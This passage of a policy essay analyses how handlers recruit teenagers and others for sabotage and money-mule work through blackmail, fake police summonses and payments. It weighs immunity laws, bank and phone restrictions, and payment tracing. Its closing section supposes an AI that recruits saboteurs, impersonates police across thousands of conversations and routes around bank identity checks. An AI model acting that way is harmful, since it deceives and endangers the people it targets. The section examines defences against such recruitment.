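|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet suspected | 10 years | 1 | 6.7 |
| Not yet suspected | 20 years | 2 | 13.3 |
| Under arrest | 10 years | 9 | 6.7 |
| Under arrest | 20 years | 18 | 13.3 |

Doubling the sentence gives an arrested man a stronger reason to cooperate, since talking would save him 4.7 years instead of 2.3. But it also discourages a man nobody suspects from coming forward, because he would lose 11.3 years by doing so instead of 5.7. Prosecutors will see the benefit in their own cases, but no one will have a record of the people who stayed silent.

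Full immunity changes this. If recruits who confess serve no prison time, a long sentence makes silence riskier and so gives them another reason to confess. Harsh penalties are therefore compatible with early reporting, but only if recruits know about the immunity and trust the authorities to honour it. The proposal by Davidi, the Israeli researcher, to let people report approaches without fear of prosecution depends on the same trust.

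### How recruiters use the fear of prosecution

Handlers can play down the threat of punishment to recruit teenagers, then use it to keep them working. According to InternetUA, the SBU warns that handlers may tell teenagers they are too young for the courts to punish, although criminal liability for some offences in Ukraine begins at 14. If a teenager later hesitates, the handler may threaten to expose him as a collaborator.

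Some handlers recruit people by threatening them with prosecution. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns* (2026) describes callers who pose as the agency's officers and accuse people of buying medicine from Russian websites. They send a fake summons with a senior official's forged signature, then offer to drop the case in return for a few tasks, which can include setting fire to a military vehicle. This blackmail would work only on someone who fears prosecution, so more frightening penalties make it more convincing.

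Other callers tell elderly people that the SBU needs their help. LB.ua mentions a retired soldier who, when police detained him, could not believe he had been working against his own country. Neither immunity nor a longer sentence would have affected him, since he thought he was already helping the authorities. A well-known rule that the SBU never gives assignments by phone might have stopped him.

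A case in the city of Rivne suggests how much an early confession could matter. Police suspect a 14-year-old girl of poisoning a soldier in January 2026 on a handler's instructions. They also suspect her of burning a military car the previous November. According to InternetUA's longer report on teenage recruits, someone promised her $1,000 for burning the car and never paid. If both accusations are true, she had over two months in which coming forward would have saved a life, but she would have had to confess to arson. The handler had reportedly installed tracking software on her phone, so using a chatbot on it might not have been safe.

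### Laws that spare people who come forward

Ukraine's criminal code exempts a citizen from liability for treason if he has done nothing to carry out a foreign state's criminal assignment and voluntarily reports it. This protects someone who agreed and then changed his mind, but not someone who has completed the first small task. Bohdan tells young people that it is never too late to go to the police and that doing so is "a mitigating circumstance". He is probably right to encourage them, but by the reasoning above, someone who thinks he won't be caught has little reason to turn himself in for a lighter sentence.

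Germany's law goes further. A court may waive punishment for someone who has worked as an agent for a foreign power if he stops voluntarily and tells the authorities what he knows. If the foreign power pressured him into it and he comes forward without delay, he is not punished under that provision at all. A blackmailed teenager who had heard of this rule would have much more reason to trust it than a promise of mitigation. It is unclear how often recruits have used either country's rule.

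Ukraine may be more lenient with children in practice than its law suggests. InternetUA reports that prosecutors have named 45 recruited minors as suspects since the full-scale invasion began, and courts have convicted 23 of them. If the SBU's figure of 365 covers the same kind of case, which it may not, about seven in eight recruited minors have not faced charges. If leniency is this common, publicizing it might bring more children forward than stressing that punishment is inevitable. The Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union goes further and regards recruited children primarily as victims of a war crime.

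The best evidence on immunity comes from price-fixing cartels. In 1993 the US Department of Justice made immunity automatic for the first member to report a cartel before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that discoveries of cartels increased just after the change and then fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with companies first confessing and later forming fewer cartels.

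Immunity is less effective with recruits than with companies. A company in a cartel has lawyers who know the rule, can name the other members, and fears that one of them will confess first. Recruits may feel some of that fear, since most of those Russia used in Europe did not work alone. But the accomplice is often a friend, and reporting him does not expose the handler.

People could also abuse immunity by doing a few paid errands and confessing just before the dangerous one. A government could limit this by granting immunity only once per person, covering only minor first tasks, and requiring recruits to hand over their pay and phones. Even if a few people still profited, forgiving minor offences such as graffiti would probably do less harm than failing to detect a planned bombing.

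### Restricting accounts and phone lines

Banks, phone companies and messaging platforms can also interrupt a recruiter's work by withdrawing services that he or his recruits need. This does not depend on anyone fearing punishment, so cutting off an account works as well on a mule who knew nothing about the crime as on one who planned it.

Singapore's Facility Restriction Framework lets the authorities limit the banking services and mobile lines of people linked to mule offences, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Investigate 210 Scammers And Money Mules In Islandwide Enforcement Operation* (2026). The restrictions can apply to people who have been convicted, people who have only been warned, and people under investigation whom officials consider a risk. The police charge only about one in six or seven of the people they investigate, so restrictions can reach many of the others,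 and sooner than a trial could.

The 210 people in that operation had links to more than 745 scams, an average of at least three and a half each. If banks had restricted each person's banking after the first scam, they might have prevented many of the rest, though scammers often use an account for several victims within a day or two. The police have published no figures on how many scams the framework prevents.

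Blocking accounts and phone lines quickly can harm people who have done nothing wrong. The suspects in the operation were between 15 and 83 years old, and some had probably believed a scammer's story. Losing a bank account or phone line can make it difficult to receive wages or pay rent, and someone under investigation may never be charged. Restrictions would be easier to defend if they allowed small everyday payments, could be appealed quickly, and expired unless the police renewed them. They should also be milder than prison in every case, which is an advantage when the authorities make mistakes.

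The other weakness is that recruiters can replace mules. The Dutch Instagram experiment suggested that a recruiter might find a new one for a few hundred euros, so when a mule is cut off, the recruiter mainly loses time and whatever money was in the account. Restrictions hinder him more if banks can find his other accounts at the same time.

Britain has given banks a financial reason to look for money mules. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money pays half. The receiving bank usually lost little before, but opening accounts carelessly now costs it money even if the police never find the mule.

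The early results are mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded about 8 per cent fewer of these frauds in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by about 12 per cent. Cases were already falling before the rule, so it may not have caused the drop. Unlike caning mules, reimbursement helps victims even if it doesn't reduce fraud. But if banks respond by refusing accounts to students or recent immigrants, innocent people will again suffer.

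### Following the payments behind sabotage

Sabotage recruits also usually work for money. *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (Euractiv, 2026), which the British defence think tank RUSI lists among its commentary, argues that "money, not ideology, recruits disposable agents" and that Europe's response should reflect this. If so, following the payments could be more useful than lengthening the recipients' sentences.

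Payments can reveal more than the recruit knows. He may have only a nickname for his handler, but if the handler paid him in cryptocurrency, his phone contains the address of the wallet that paid him. Many cryptocurrencies record transfers publicly, so investigators can look for other people paid from the same wallet, perhaps including some who haven't acted yet. When a recruit sells his cryptocurrency for cash, the exchange he uses may know his name.

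Handlers can get around this. Israeli prosecutors accuse Or Beilin of receiving about $9,000 in cryptocurrency from Iran for jobs that included leaving cash in public places, according to JNS. If other recruits collected that cash, no public record would connect them to the wallet. A payment of a few hundred euros is also hard to distinguish from a gift or legitimate freelance pay.

Britain's reimbursement rule would not help here, because it depends on a victim who wants their money back. When a handler pays an arsonist, both wanted the transfer, so neither complains to the bank.

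Blocking payments doesn't stop a handler who makes none. Lavrynovych set his fires in return for a promise, and the girl in Rivne apparently received nothing for the car. About 80 per cent of the recruited Ukrainian minors in an analysis cited by InternetUA carried out tasks for money, so about a fifth had some other reason.

### What would work against an AI recruiter

Warnings would need little change if the recruiter were an AI, because someone who is offered a job photographing a substation and then one burning it can recognise the pattern without knowing who wrote the messages. But warnings that rely on clumsy language or an implausible story would become less useful, since an AI could write fluently in Hebrew or Ukrainian and adjust the story for each person. It could also impersonate the police in thousands of conversations at once, and heavy penalties would make its threats more effective,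 as they do for the FSB's callers.

If the AI runs on its developer's computers, reporting it could achieve more than reporting a handler in Krasnodar, because the company could also look for other people the AI had approached. But the police would have to consider that the handler might be software and know which company to call. Otherwise the report might still prevent the planned crime, but it would not stop the AI from approaching somebody else.

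Immunity for people who come forward early would be just as useful against an AI recruiter as against a human one, because it can stop a crime before anyone identifies the recruiter. Offering an arrested proxy a shorter sentence for testifying against his organiser would be less useful, since there might be no organiser to put on trial. Prosecutors could reward him for handing over his phone, because his messages and payment records would still have value. But police with a warrant can often search the phone without his cooperation, so the argument that long sentences help investigators is weaker here.

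Banks can restrict accounts even when there is no one to arrest. An AI can't pass a bank's identity check in its own name, so it would need an account that belongs to a person or company, or a cryptocurrency wallet that requires no check. A bank that notices a student's account receiving and forwarding unusual sums can freeze it without knowing whether a gang or an AI is instructing the student. The AI could avoid the bank by recruiting people who work for a cause or believe a false promise of payment, but it would still need a way to communicate with them.
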